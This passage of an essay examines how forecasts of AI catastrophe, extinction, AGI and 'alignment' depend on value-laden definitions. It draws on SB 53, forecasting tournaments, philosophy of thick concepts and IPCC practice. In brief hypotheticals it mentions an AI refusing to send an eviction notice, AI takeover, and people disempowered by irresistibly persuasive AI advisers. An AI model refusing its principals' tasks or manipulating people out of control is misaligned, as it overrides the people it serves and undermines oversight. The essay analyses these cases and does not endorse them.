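| OpenAI, "severe harm" | thousands killed or gravely injured | hundreds of billions of dollars | 3 to 4 |
| Tournament, catastrophe | over 800 million killed | – | 8.9 |
| Tournament, extinction | all but 5,000 | – | 9.9 |

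The thresholds span almost ten orders of magnitude. Even without the two kinds of incident, which nobody calls catastrophes, the tournament's extinction threshold is about 160 million times SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk.

Much of this range reflects the definitions' different purposes. A definition used to decide when a state's emergency services are told about a dangerous model needs a threshold far below the death of a tenth of humanity. But a reader who sees a company rate its "catastrophic risk" as low can't tell from the phrase whether the company means 51 casualties or 800 million.

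### Fifty people or a billion dollars

SB 53 puts 51 deaths, 51 serious injuries and slightly over $1 billion of property damage in the same category. The casualty threshold was 100 people in an earlier version of the bill analysed by a California State Assembly committee, and 50 in a later committee analysis. The damage threshold stayed at $1 billion, so the damage equated with one casualty doubled from $10 million to $20 million. In OpenAI's framework, that figure is about $100 million, taking 2,000 people and $200 billion as the low ends of its ranges.

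Lawmakers probably didn't mean these figures to put a price on a life. They like round numbers, and two conditions joined by "or" don't set an exchange rate between deaths and money. For example, an incident with 40 deaths and $900 million of damage meets neither condition. Still, lawmakers had to decide that a cyberattack that destroys a lot of property but hurts no one belongs in the same category as a massacre. Someone who thinks that no loss of property is comparable to 50 deaths would have left out the damage condition.

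The words "single incident" also exclude harm that builds up over many separate events. If faulty software killed one patient a week in hospitals across the country, more than 50 people would die in a year, but SB 53 would probably treat each death as a separate incident. The deaths would also fall outside the law's three kinds of conduct. One reason to limit the law to sudden disasters is that it is easier to tell when they have happened and what caused them, but the patients' families might object that their losses are just as serious.

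The tournament's five-year window is longer but has a similar effect. If people had fewer and fewer children until only 5,000 humans were left, that would count as extinction under the tournament's definitions but not as a catastrophe.

SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. The US military could lawfully use AI to kill thousands of people, and the law would not count this as a catastrophic risk. The exclusion may only reflect the limits of what California can regulate, but anyone who uses the definition in a forecast also adopts the exclusion.

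### What forecasters said in 2022

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, about 30 of whom specialised in AI. They worked through four stages, revising their forecasts and written reasons in teams. The organisers gave prizes for good reasons.

Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for many decades, so the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. This works better with a count of deaths than with an undefined "catastrophe", because participants have to guess only each other's beliefs, not their values too.

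Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute, gives these medians for the risk from AI:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of humans die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans left | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

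For 2100, the superforecasters' estimate for catastrophe is 5.6 times their estimate for extinction, and the experts' is 4 times theirs. The experts' estimates are 5.6 times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and 7.9 times for extinction. Confusing the two thresholds can therefore produce almost as large an error as confusing the two groups.

The threshold can also change which danger looks greater. Superforecasters gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill over 10% of humanity by 2100, nearly twice their figure for AI. But they gave only a 0.074% chance that nuclear weapons would cause extinction, about a fifth of their figure for AI. Two people who accept these forecasts could still disagree about which danger is worse. One who thinks 800 million deaths are already close to the worst possible outcome would worry more about nuclear weapons, while one who thinks extinction is far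 worse, because it also prevents all future lives, might worry more about AI.

The forecasters with the best reciprocal scores tended to give lower risks. The top fifth of superforecasters by this measure gave a median probability of 0.088% for extinction by 2100. But superforecasters scored well mainly because they were good at predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar notes that they are a small social group who have often discussed forecasts together.

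We now have some evidence about the participants' accuracy on other questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* examines the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred on four tests, and experts 24.6%. One of the four was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, to which superforecasters gave 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

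The olympiad result is a weak reason to prefer the experts' forecasts of catastrophe. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. Forecasters who were wrong about the olympiad expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, but the pace of improvement is only one part of a forecast about whether AI will kill people.

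### Who counts as human, and what AI has to do

The institute followed the tournament with a smaller project in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They asked whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and replaced the idea of lost potential with three conditions, any of which would be enough:

- Humanity goes extinct.
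- The human population falls below 1 million before 2100 and stays there for at least a million years.
- World GDP falls below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, before 2100 and stays there for at least a million years.

The condition on GDP is mostly an indirect count of deaths, though it may look like another comparison of money with lives. One participant worked out that an economy that small would mean at least 85% of people had died.

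Counting survivors requires a definition of a human. Rosenberg and colleagues include any biological creature that descends from the people of 2022 through a chain of live births, could have children with them, or would look like a member of the genus *Homo* to at least half of a hypothetical panel of biology professors. Descendants who slowly evolved into another species would still count. It also wouldn't be a catastrophe if everyone chose to become software, and Greenblatt uses the same rule. But if kind and happy machines replaced us, as Derek Shiller recommends, humanity would count as extinct. The definition gives no weight to animals or to AIs that can suffer.

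These rules settle most cases in advance, but they depend on a value judgement about which successors matter. A panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder, would decide unclear cases, such as whether everybody really did *choose* to become software.

A similar panel would decide whether AI was the cause. More than 80% of its members would have to believe that the catastrophe wouldn't have happened without developments in AI after 2022. (If humanity were extinct, of course, no panel could meet. The clairvoyant in Tetlock's test would have to work out what its members would have said.)

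This test of causation differs from SB 53's. A nuclear war over chip factories could meet it if the war wouldn't have started without recent progress in AI, even if no AI system did anything wrong. SB 53 would exclude that war because a model itself has to do something on the law's list. Suppose instead that a model helps terrorists finish a weapon in three months rather than a year. The attack might have happened anyway, so AI might not count as its cause under the first test, but the model may well have "materially" contributed to it under SB 53. People who want to hold AI developers responsible for such help have a reason to prefer SB 53's test.

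### A narrower gap, depending on how we measure it

Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 22 people because they disagreed. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well, many of them recommended by Open Philanthropy's staff. Both groups spent eight weeks reading, arguing online and talking in pairs. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

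From start to end, the median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.1% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants. The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, and they gave similar chances (90% for sceptics and 88% for the concerned group) that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans in everything relevant, whether it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

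Everyone answered the same written question, so the gap between 0.12% and 20% must come almost entirely from different expectations about what will happen, rather than different ideas of what counts as a catastrophe.

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about wider sets of outcomes. One was AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. Another combined extinction, a population fall of more than half, and very low well-being. The table compares the medians.

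| What AI causes | Sceptics | Concerned | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 20 | 167 |
| Death of over 60% of people by 2100 | 1% | 32% | 31 | 32 |
| Extinction, halved population or very low well-being by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 27 | 4.6 |
| The same, within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |

The third row separates the effect of including more outcomes from that of extending the deadline. Including more outcomes by 2100 widened the gap in percentage points but made the ratio far smaller. Extending the deadline reduced both, and is the only reason the gap in percentage points narrowed overall.

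The two groups agree in the last row, but they also disagree about timing. Sceptics gave a 12% chance that one of the bad outcomes would happen between 2100 and 2200, and 20% for the rest of the thousand years. The concerned group gave 3% and 1%, because they expected most of the danger to come before 2100. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (80,000 Hours, 2024) correctly emphasises that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years, but this gives little guidance to a government deciding what to do this decade.

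The two groups were also worried about different things.

| Outcome by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| AI causes extinction intentionally | 0.02% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction that nobody intended | 0.01% | 3% |
| Population falls by more than half, without extinction | 1% | 5% |
| Very low well-being, mainly because people misuse AI | 4% | 2% |
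| Very low well-being, mainly from AI without human direction | 2.5% | 1% |

If we add up the medians, low well-being makes up about 86% of the sceptics' total, while extinction makes up about two-thirds of the concerned group's. The sceptics thought low well-being more likely than the concerned group did, so they look almost unworried if the question covers only extinction. Several objected to being seen that way, and one said a 1% risk would be high.

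Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask participants which of these outcomes they would call catastrophic, so the results don't show that the groups have different values. Each group had 11 people, chosen for their disagreement, so the exact figures are weak evidence about experts or superforecasters in general.

### Harms that no death toll includes

If catastrophe meant extinction, the four invented forecasters, who have the same beliefs, would all answer 2%. They would agree only because the question would no longer cover a permanent dictatorship or a world in which AIs hold power.

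One of the concerned participants slightly lowered their forecast of existential catastrophe because the discussions had made them give more weight to futures in which AI takes over without humans immediately dying out. They put about 10% on such a takeover. Anyone who saw only the lower forecast would think this participant had become more optimistic about AI, when they had partly shifted their concern to a different bad outcome.

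Instead of fitting everything into one count, forecasters could ask separate countable questions about tyranny, loss of influence and suffering. Rosenberg and colleagues did this for well-being, and gave a global surveillance state as an example of what could lower it. They defined well-being as very low if the median country scored below 4 out of 10 on how people rate their own lives. In 2020–22 the median country was Bolivia, with about 5.7.

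Anyone could look up that score, but it misses a great deal. A country of a million people counts as much as India, and if life became unbearable in slightly under half of all countries, the median country's score might hardly change. People who live under constant surveillance may also be afraid to give a low score.

Loss of influence is harder to count. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants in what year, if ever, they expected to agree that AI had displaced humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future". The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom said "never". Some participants added that such a change wouldn't necessarily be bad. Participants had to forecast their own future judgement, which might depend on what they regarded as real power. A question writer could instead ask how many armies require a human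 to approve each use of a weapon. The answer would be easy to check, but officers would count as being in charge even if they always approved what the AI recommended.

Dictatorship falls between the two. We could ask whether, in 2100, fewer than 5% of people will live in countries where a ruling party has lost an election and left office in the previous 30 years. People who admire one-party states and people who fear them could agree on the answer. No such question can establish that a dictatorship is permanent, but a dictatorship that had lasted 30 years would be bad enough for most purposes.

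If the outcomes don't overlap, readers can add up the ones they regard as catastrophic. Rosenberg and colleagues worded their list to allow this. But readers would need each forecaster's answers, because medians can't simply be added. The concerned group's medians for the six bad outcomes add up to 23.5%, while its median for at least one of the six happening was 35%.

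## Which quantities can be stated without value judgements, and what is lost

People with opposed values could agree more fully on the results for some of the nine quantities than for others. For each quantity, the table gives the stage at which values enter, the best neutral restatement (a version that people with different values would settle in the same way) and what the restatement omits.

| Quantity | How values enter | Neutral restatement | What it omits |
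|---|---|---|---|
| AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | measure, with a verdict for work such as teaching | Machines pass set tests on the tasks that earned over half of US wages in 2025 | unpaid work, and whether a machine does the job decently |
| AGI as a score on mental abilities | measure | A model's score on each published test, with a named grader | the point at which a machine is generally intelligent |
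| AGI as a checklist | topic, and some measure | The same list, with numbers in place of "reliably" and "robust" | whether a system that passes could do much else |
| HLMI and FAOL | verdict on what being human adds to a job | Machines do a named list of tasks in each occupation more cheaply and with fewer errors | a nurse's company, a judge's authority |
| Transformative AI | verdict on the historical comparison, or measure if growth replaces it | World output grows by over 30% in a year, according to a named agency | surveillance, weapons and who holds power |
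| Time horizon | measure | The 50% horizon on a fixed set of tasks that a program can score | whether anyone would want the work |
| Aligned system | verdict | How often a model exceeds its written permissions in fixed scenarios | whether the people who wrote the permissions deserve obedience |
| Existential catastrophe | verdict | Separate probabilities for extinction, for AIs commanding most armies, and so on | whether the future that follows is worth having |
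| Catastrophe as deaths or damage | measure | Over 10% of people die within five years | tyranny, loss of control and slow harms |

When a quantity concerns what AI can do, value judgements mostly enter through the choice of measure. A test of ability needs a pass mark, but somebody can write that down in advance. Quantities that concern how AI behaves or what becomes of humanity require a judgement about whether the behaviour or outcome is good. Words such as "should" and "desirable" imply a standard without stating it, so two people can read the same definition and apply different standards.

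Whether a forecast requires a value judgement depends more on its wording than on its subject. Full automation of labour is about ability, but forecasting it requires a judgement about which work to count, because the definition excludes work for which being human is "intrinsically" advantageous. Counting the dead takes very little moral judgement, even though mass death is among the worst things anyone forecasts.

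Some restatements also lose more of the original question than others. A time horizon on a fixed set of programming tasks covers most of what someone wants to know about how well AI can program. But people who ask about existential catastrophe usually want to know whether humanity's future will be worth having, and a restatement without value judgements leaves that out.

### Wording, facts and values

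The 2026 review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* found that much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from different definitions and targets, so it would be a mistake to conclude that most disagreement about AI is moral. In its example, a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045" may both be right. They could have identical values and still give different dates, because the researcher is forecasting when a capability will first exist and the economist is forecasting when it will change the economy.

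The review itself uses two definitions of HLMI. In one place HLMI means machines that outperform humans at every task, and in another it means systems that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is much easier to achieve. (Language models drafted most of the text, and researchers checked it.)

The review also found that substantial disagreement remains when people use the same definition and the same information, even among colleagues with similar training. It is a synthesis of other people's work and doesn't measure how much each source of disagreement contributes. That would be hard to do even with full information. Suppose two forecasters give these dates for AGI under two definitions:

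| | Definition A | Definition B |
|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 2031 | 2040 |
| Second forecaster | 2037 | 2045 |

The first forecaster prefers definition A and the second prefers B, so they publish 2031 and 2045, 14 years apart. If both used A, the gap would be 6 years, and if both used B, it would be 5. The difference in definitions therefore accounts for 8 or 9 of the 14 years, depending on which definition both use.

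To find out whether those years reflect values or only wording, we would have to ask the forecasters why they chose their definitions. The review recommends checking whether experts differ about facts, theoretical models or values, but it doesn't sort the disagreements about definitions this way, so we can't tell from its finding how much of the dispute over AGI is moral.

### Can anyone isolate the descriptive part?

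Every restatement in the table omits something, and philosophers disagree about whether this is inevitable. Some think we can always separate what a thick concept describes from how it evaluates. In *The Structure of Science* (1961), Ernest Nagel distinguished two kinds of value judgement. A doctor who concludes from a red blood cell count that a patient is anaemic makes a characterising judgement, about how far something fits a given standard. If the doctor adds that anaemia is bad, that is an appraising judgement, which endorses the standard. Nagel thought science could manage with characterising judgements alone.

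R. M. Hare had a similar view of moral words. He thought that people who reject the sexual morality behind "chaste" can still use the word in scare quotes to express a neutral concept that covers the same cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* calls this concept "des-chaste". Hare thought an outsider could learn to apply it by noticing what the cases have in common.

John McDowell argued that this is impossible. He imagined an outsider who has no grasp of a community's values, even in imagination:

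1. If a neutral description covered exactly the cases that a thick term covers, the outsider could learn to apply the term to new cases without understanding its evaluative point.
2. The outsider couldn't do this.
3. So no neutral description covers exactly the same cases.

Hare rejects the second premise. McDowell's supporters defend it by saying that the cases resemble each other only in evaluative ways. Cruel acts, for example, may share no distinguishing feature except their cruelty. Putnam agreed, and in a passage quoted by the Mises Review he added that nobody can say what "cruel" means descriptively without using the word or a synonym.

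Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka hold an intermediate view. They think the descriptive and evaluative parts are separable but accept that the descriptive part alone doesn't determine which cases a term covers. On their analysis, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calling something "distributively just" means that it is good and that certain unspecified features of how it distributes things make it good. The description limits the relevant features to those of distribution, but we still need to judge which of them make a distribution good.

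"Disempowerment" combines a description, that humans lose control of something to machines, with a judgement that the thing is important for humans to control. People handed the timing of traffic lights over to machines decades ago, and nobody calls that disempowerment, because controlling traffic lights ourselves isn't important enough. Deciding which things are important enough requires a value judgement.

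A follower of Hare could try to define disempowerment without value judgements, for example by saying that humans are disempowered once no group of them could change who commands the armies, runs the courts or controls the money supply, even if it tried. Someone who thinks it doesn't matter whether people or machines rule could apply this definition, and would probably classify most futures the same way a worried AI researcher would.

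The rule works less well in unfamiliar cases. For example, people might be able to dismiss their AI advisers at any time but never want to, because the advisers are so persuasive. The rule doesn't count these people as disempowered, since they could take back power if they tried, but many worried researchers would. We could add a clause about persuasion, but then, as McDowell would expect, we would have trouble distinguishing persuasion that robs people of control from advice that merely informs them.

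His argument assumes a community that agrees on how to use a word, but AI forecasters don't agree on how to use "disempowerment". In the survey of AI safety leaders, some respondents didn't count futures that human values still shape, while another seems to have counted any permanent loss of control. No single description could match both uses. This doesn't show that the word can't be described, because a different description might fit each respondent's use.

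Other people reject the word "disempowerment" altogether, as many reject "chaste". Richard Sutton could accept every fact in a forecast of disempowerment and prefer to call the outcome "succession". Hare's theory allows for this, since people who reject the attitude behind a word can use another word for the same events. "Transfer of control to AI" is more neutral than either word, but it doesn't solve the problem of the traffic lights.

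Whether "aligned" can be applied without a value judgement depends on what it means. If an aligned system is one that tries to do what a named person wants, even an outsider who hates that person could learn to recognise it. This supports Hare and Nagel, at least when the person's wishes are clear and consistent. If an aligned system is one that acts as it ought to, the word describes little beyond the fact that we are judging an AI's conduct. In that sense, the housing-office AI that refuses to send an eviction notice is aligned only if it is right about the eviction, and a neutral account of its behaviour can't settle whether it is.

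An AI judge might look like the outsider that McDowell thought impossible, because after training on thousands of human verdicts about alignment, it could perhaps predict the next one without caring about any of them. McDowell could reply that the judge had picked up the values from the text, as an anthropologist can grasp a foreign morality in imagination without adopting it. Question writers also need criteria that people can read, so a perfect description that exists only in a neural network's weights wouldn't help them much.

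Fortunately, forecasters can use an imperfect description if it goes wrong only in unlikely cases. As before, let $p_i$ be the probability of outcome $i$, and let $c_v(i)$ equal 1 if a person with values $v$ places that outcome under the term $T$. Let $d(i)$ equal 1 if the neutral restatement $D$ covers it. Then

$$\left|P_v(T) - P(D)\right| \le \sum_i p_i \left|c_v(i) - d(i)\right|.$$

The restatement changes someone's answer by at most the total probability of the outcomes they would classify differently. If irresistible advisers have a probability of one in a thousand, leaving them out changes the forecast by at most a tenth of a percentage point. But replacing "catastrophe" with "extinction" in the four-outcome example lowers the answer by 18 percentage points for someone who counts all three bad outcomes as catastrophes. For forecasting, the probability of the cases people would classify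 differently therefore matters more than whether McDowell is right in principle.

### Should forecasters leave values out?

Max Weber gave the classic defence of value-free reporting in his lecture *Science as a Vocation* (1917). He argued that a scientist can tell people what will follow from a choice and which means will serve their ends, but can't tell them, as a scientist, which ends to choose. Jeffrey's proposal that scientists report probabilities and leave decisions to others fits this division of labour. Gregor Betz added in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013) that scientists who can't assert a precise claim without weighing the consequences of being wrong can instead give a range or admit ignorance, hedging until what they say is beyond reasonable doubt.

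*Straightening the 'Value-Laden Turn'* (Stamenkovic, 2023) lists three original arguments for this ideal: it protects the integrity of science, respects the autonomy of people who use the results, and preserves public trust. The autonomy argument seems most relevant to AI. A legislator who thinks permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction has little use for a probability of catastrophe that doesn't count tyranny.

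Brown's *For Values in Science* describes a near consensus among philosophers who study science and values that the ideal is untenable, though new defences keep appearing. Stamenkovic himself wants to minimise rather than exclude the influence of values when scientists accept or reject claims.

Jeffrey and Betz were also concerned with uncertainty, which is a separate problem from definitions. A forecaster could follow both and report a hedged "1% to 3% chance of catastrophe" while counting only extinction as catastrophe. Dealing with the definition requires something closer to Nagel's approach of making the claim conditional, as in "If catastrophe means extinction or permanent tyranny, its probability is 10%."

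Alexandrova objects that this only moves the value judgement, because somebody still has to choose the definition that follows the "if". She considers three ways to choose it without making a value judgement:

- Researchers could use the ordinary meaning of the word. But people disagree about what well-being is even within one community.
- They could report results for every existing definition. But there are too many, including well-being as knowledge of God and well-being as a meditative state.
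- They could leave the choice to philosophers or democratic decision-makers. But value judgements come up throughout a study, and researchers often learn about values from facts. Developmental psychologists think that attachment is crucial to a child's well-being partly because they know what institutions do to orphans.

The second objection is much weaker for forecasts than for psychology. A psychologist who wants results for another definition of well-being may have to run another study, but a forecaster only has to publish one probability for each outcome. Ten contested outcomes allow 1,024 definitions of catastrophe, and readers can calculate the probability of catastrophe under any of them from the ten published probabilities.

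The third objection still applies, because someone has to draw up the list of outcomes. If the list has a single entry for "AIs kill everyone", a totalist can't use it to distinguish futures in which the AIs live happily from those in which they feel nothing. A forecaster who had never considered the welfare of AIs wouldn't think to divide that entry.

A neutral definition can also change what a term refers to. Prinzing, in *Positive psychology is value-laden*, argues that people care about happiness because they think it is good, so psychologists who ignore this when defining it may end up studying something else under the same name. Prinzing adds that researchers who claim to be neutral protect their value judgements from criticism. An AI company that reports a low "catastrophic risk" but counts only deaths could likewise protect its judgement about what counts as a catastrophe, perhaps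 without meaning to.

Alexandrova would therefore keep mixed claims, subject to three rules. Researchers should state the value judgements behind their measures and check whether their results hold under rival views. If the results don't hold, researchers should choose the measure together with the people it affects. Her example is the UK's Office for National Statistics, which consulted the public between 2010 and 2012 on how to measure national well-being. It combined people's reports of happiness, life satisfaction and sense of meaning with facts such as life expectancy. She admits that such exercises are expensive and may not succeed.

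An existential catastrophe would affect everyone alive and, on many views, people who don't exist yet. Forecasters can't consult future generations, but they could survey the public on which outcomes it considers catastrophic and publish the answers next to the probabilities.

Holroyd, in *Evaluating Alexandrova on Nagel*, agrees that choosing a definition involves values but thinks researchers should still make their conclusions conditional. He imagines an economist who measures class by asking people which class they belong to, and finds a strong link between class and saving. If the economist adds the condition "if class is understood as self-identification", later researchers are less likely to apply the result to class defined by occupation, and someone may think to test that too. Holroyd adds that an unconditional conclusion risks the imposition that Alexandrova wants to prevent.

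Holroyd also answers Ludwig's objection that definitions contain further contested words, which need definitions of their own. A sociologist who studies religiosity and friendship might never finish defining either. Holroyd replies that this is no reason to give up on definitions, just as we don't give up laws against theft because they fail to stop every burglary.

Holroyd seems to be right about forecasts, where adding the condition takes only a few words. Alexandrova's rules are still useful for deciding which conditions to include, though they may be hard to apply. Gost (2023), in *Representation-Affecting Claims*, supports Alexandrova's aims but notes that people disagree about what a value judgement is, so they may not agree on which claims are mixed. Gost also finds it unclear why researchers should consult members of the public rather than their elected representatives.

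### Dangerous warming

Climate scientists have dealt with a similar problem for decades. In the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, governments agreed to prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system". Evidence can settle whether a change in the climate is anthropogenic, meaning caused by humans. To decide whether it is dangerous, we also have to judge how bad it would be to lose a coral reef, or an island where 10,000 people live.

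Warming can be stated neutrally in degrees. The figure depends on some conventions, such as comparing today's temperature with the average for 1850–1900, but a coal company director and a resident of Tuvalu, a low-lying Pacific country, can both accept it. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments agreed to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Values influenced where they set those limits, but anyone can check whether the world has passed them. However, the resident of Tuvalu can't work out from the temperature alone whether they will still have a home there.

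The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, links the two with five "reasons for concern", which it introduced in 2001:

- harm to unique and threatened systems, such as coral reefs and the way of life of Arctic peoples
- extreme weather
- the uneven distribution of harm between people and regions
- the total damage worldwide
- large and possibly irreversible changes, such as the collapse of an ice sheet

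The IPCC draws these as five columns beside a temperature scale, with colours that show the risk rising from undetectable to very high. According to its 2022 report on impacts, the risk becomes very high at about 1.5°C for unique and threatened systems and about 2°C for extreme weather.

Readers who are mainly worried about the poorest countries can look at the column for distribution, and those who care about overall harm can look at the one for total damage. The IPCC doesn't add the columns together or say which temperature is dangerous, a question it has said involves value judgements as well as an assessment of risk.

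Betz argued that scientists can advise governments without making value judgements, citing the IPCC, whose authors hedge their findings and state how confident they are. Stephen John disputed this in a 2015 reply. The IPCC's "reasons for concern" seem to support John, since experts have to decide how much harm makes a risk "high". But they make that judgement separately for each kind of harm, so readers can disagree with one judgement and still use the others.

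AI forecasters could make a similar chart, with columns for deaths, tyranny, loss of human control and the suffering of AIs, but they have no equivalent of the temperature scale to put beside it. More warming makes every harm on the IPCC's chart worse, and no single measure of AI is linked to all the harms in this way. A longer time horizon may make a takeover more likely, but we can infer little from it about whether a government will use AI to spy on its citizens.

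### A floor and a ceiling

A forecaster who wants to give a single headline number can still show how much it depends on values. Alexandrova's second rule, which is to check whether a result holds on rival views, suggests a way to do this. Add up the probabilities of the outcomes that every value system in play counts as catastrophic, and then of those that at least one of them counts:

$$\text{floor} = \sum_i p_i \min_v c_v(i), \qquad \text{ceiling} = \sum_i p_i \max_v c_v(i).$$

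For each outcome, $c_v(i)$ lies between its minimum and maximum across the value systems. So whichever of these value systems a person holds, their probability of catastrophe must lie between the floor and the ceiling. The gap between the two is the total probability of the contested outcomes.

In the four-outcome example, the floor is 2% and the ceiling is 20%, so the probability depends heavily on value judgements. They would hardly matter if the floor and ceiling were close together.

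The floor can be lower than the probability of catastrophe under any single definition. Paul Christiano gave 20% for mass death, 22% for AI takeover and 46% for an irreversibly messed-up future. Only a takeover in which most people die meets all three definitions, and he put that at 11%. The floor is therefore 11% and the ceiling 46%.

The method can also show that two forecasters must disagree about facts. If one forecaster's floor is above the other's ceiling, their answers will differ whichever of the values under consideration each of them applies. In a rough example from the Forecasting Research Institute's project on AI risk, the groups' medians for existential catastrophe by 2100 can serve as floors, and their medians for the broader set of bad outcomes by 2100 can serve as ceilings.

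| Group | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.12% | 7.6% |
| Concerned participants | 20% | 35% |

Going by the medians, a sceptic with the broadest view of catastrophe would give it a lower probability than a concerned participant with the narrowest view. Disagreement about which of these outcomes are catastrophic therefore can't explain the gap between the groups. But the questions didn't cover people living contentedly under a dictatorship or AI rule. If the sceptics thought such futures fairly likely, counting them as catastrophes could raise the sceptics' highest probability above 20%.

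Forecasters can bracket dates in the same way. In the invented economy of software, office work and care, a forecaster could publish two dates: 2030 if work is weighted by wages, and 2038 if it is weighted by hours. An employer and a trade union could then each use the date that suits their purpose.

The main difficulty is deciding which value systems to include. In the four-outcome example, including people who would welcome human extinction for the sake of other animals lowers the lower bound to 0%. The upper bound rises to 100% if we also include anyone who thinks that factory farming has already made the world a catastrophe and that nothing can now make up for it. The resulting range, 0% to 100%, is correct but useless.

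Forecasters could exclude any view held by fewer than, say, 5% of the public. The 5% threshold would be a convention, but excluding small minorities would be a value judgement, which those minorities might resent. If forecasters also publish the probability of each outcome, people whose views were excluded can work out their own totals.
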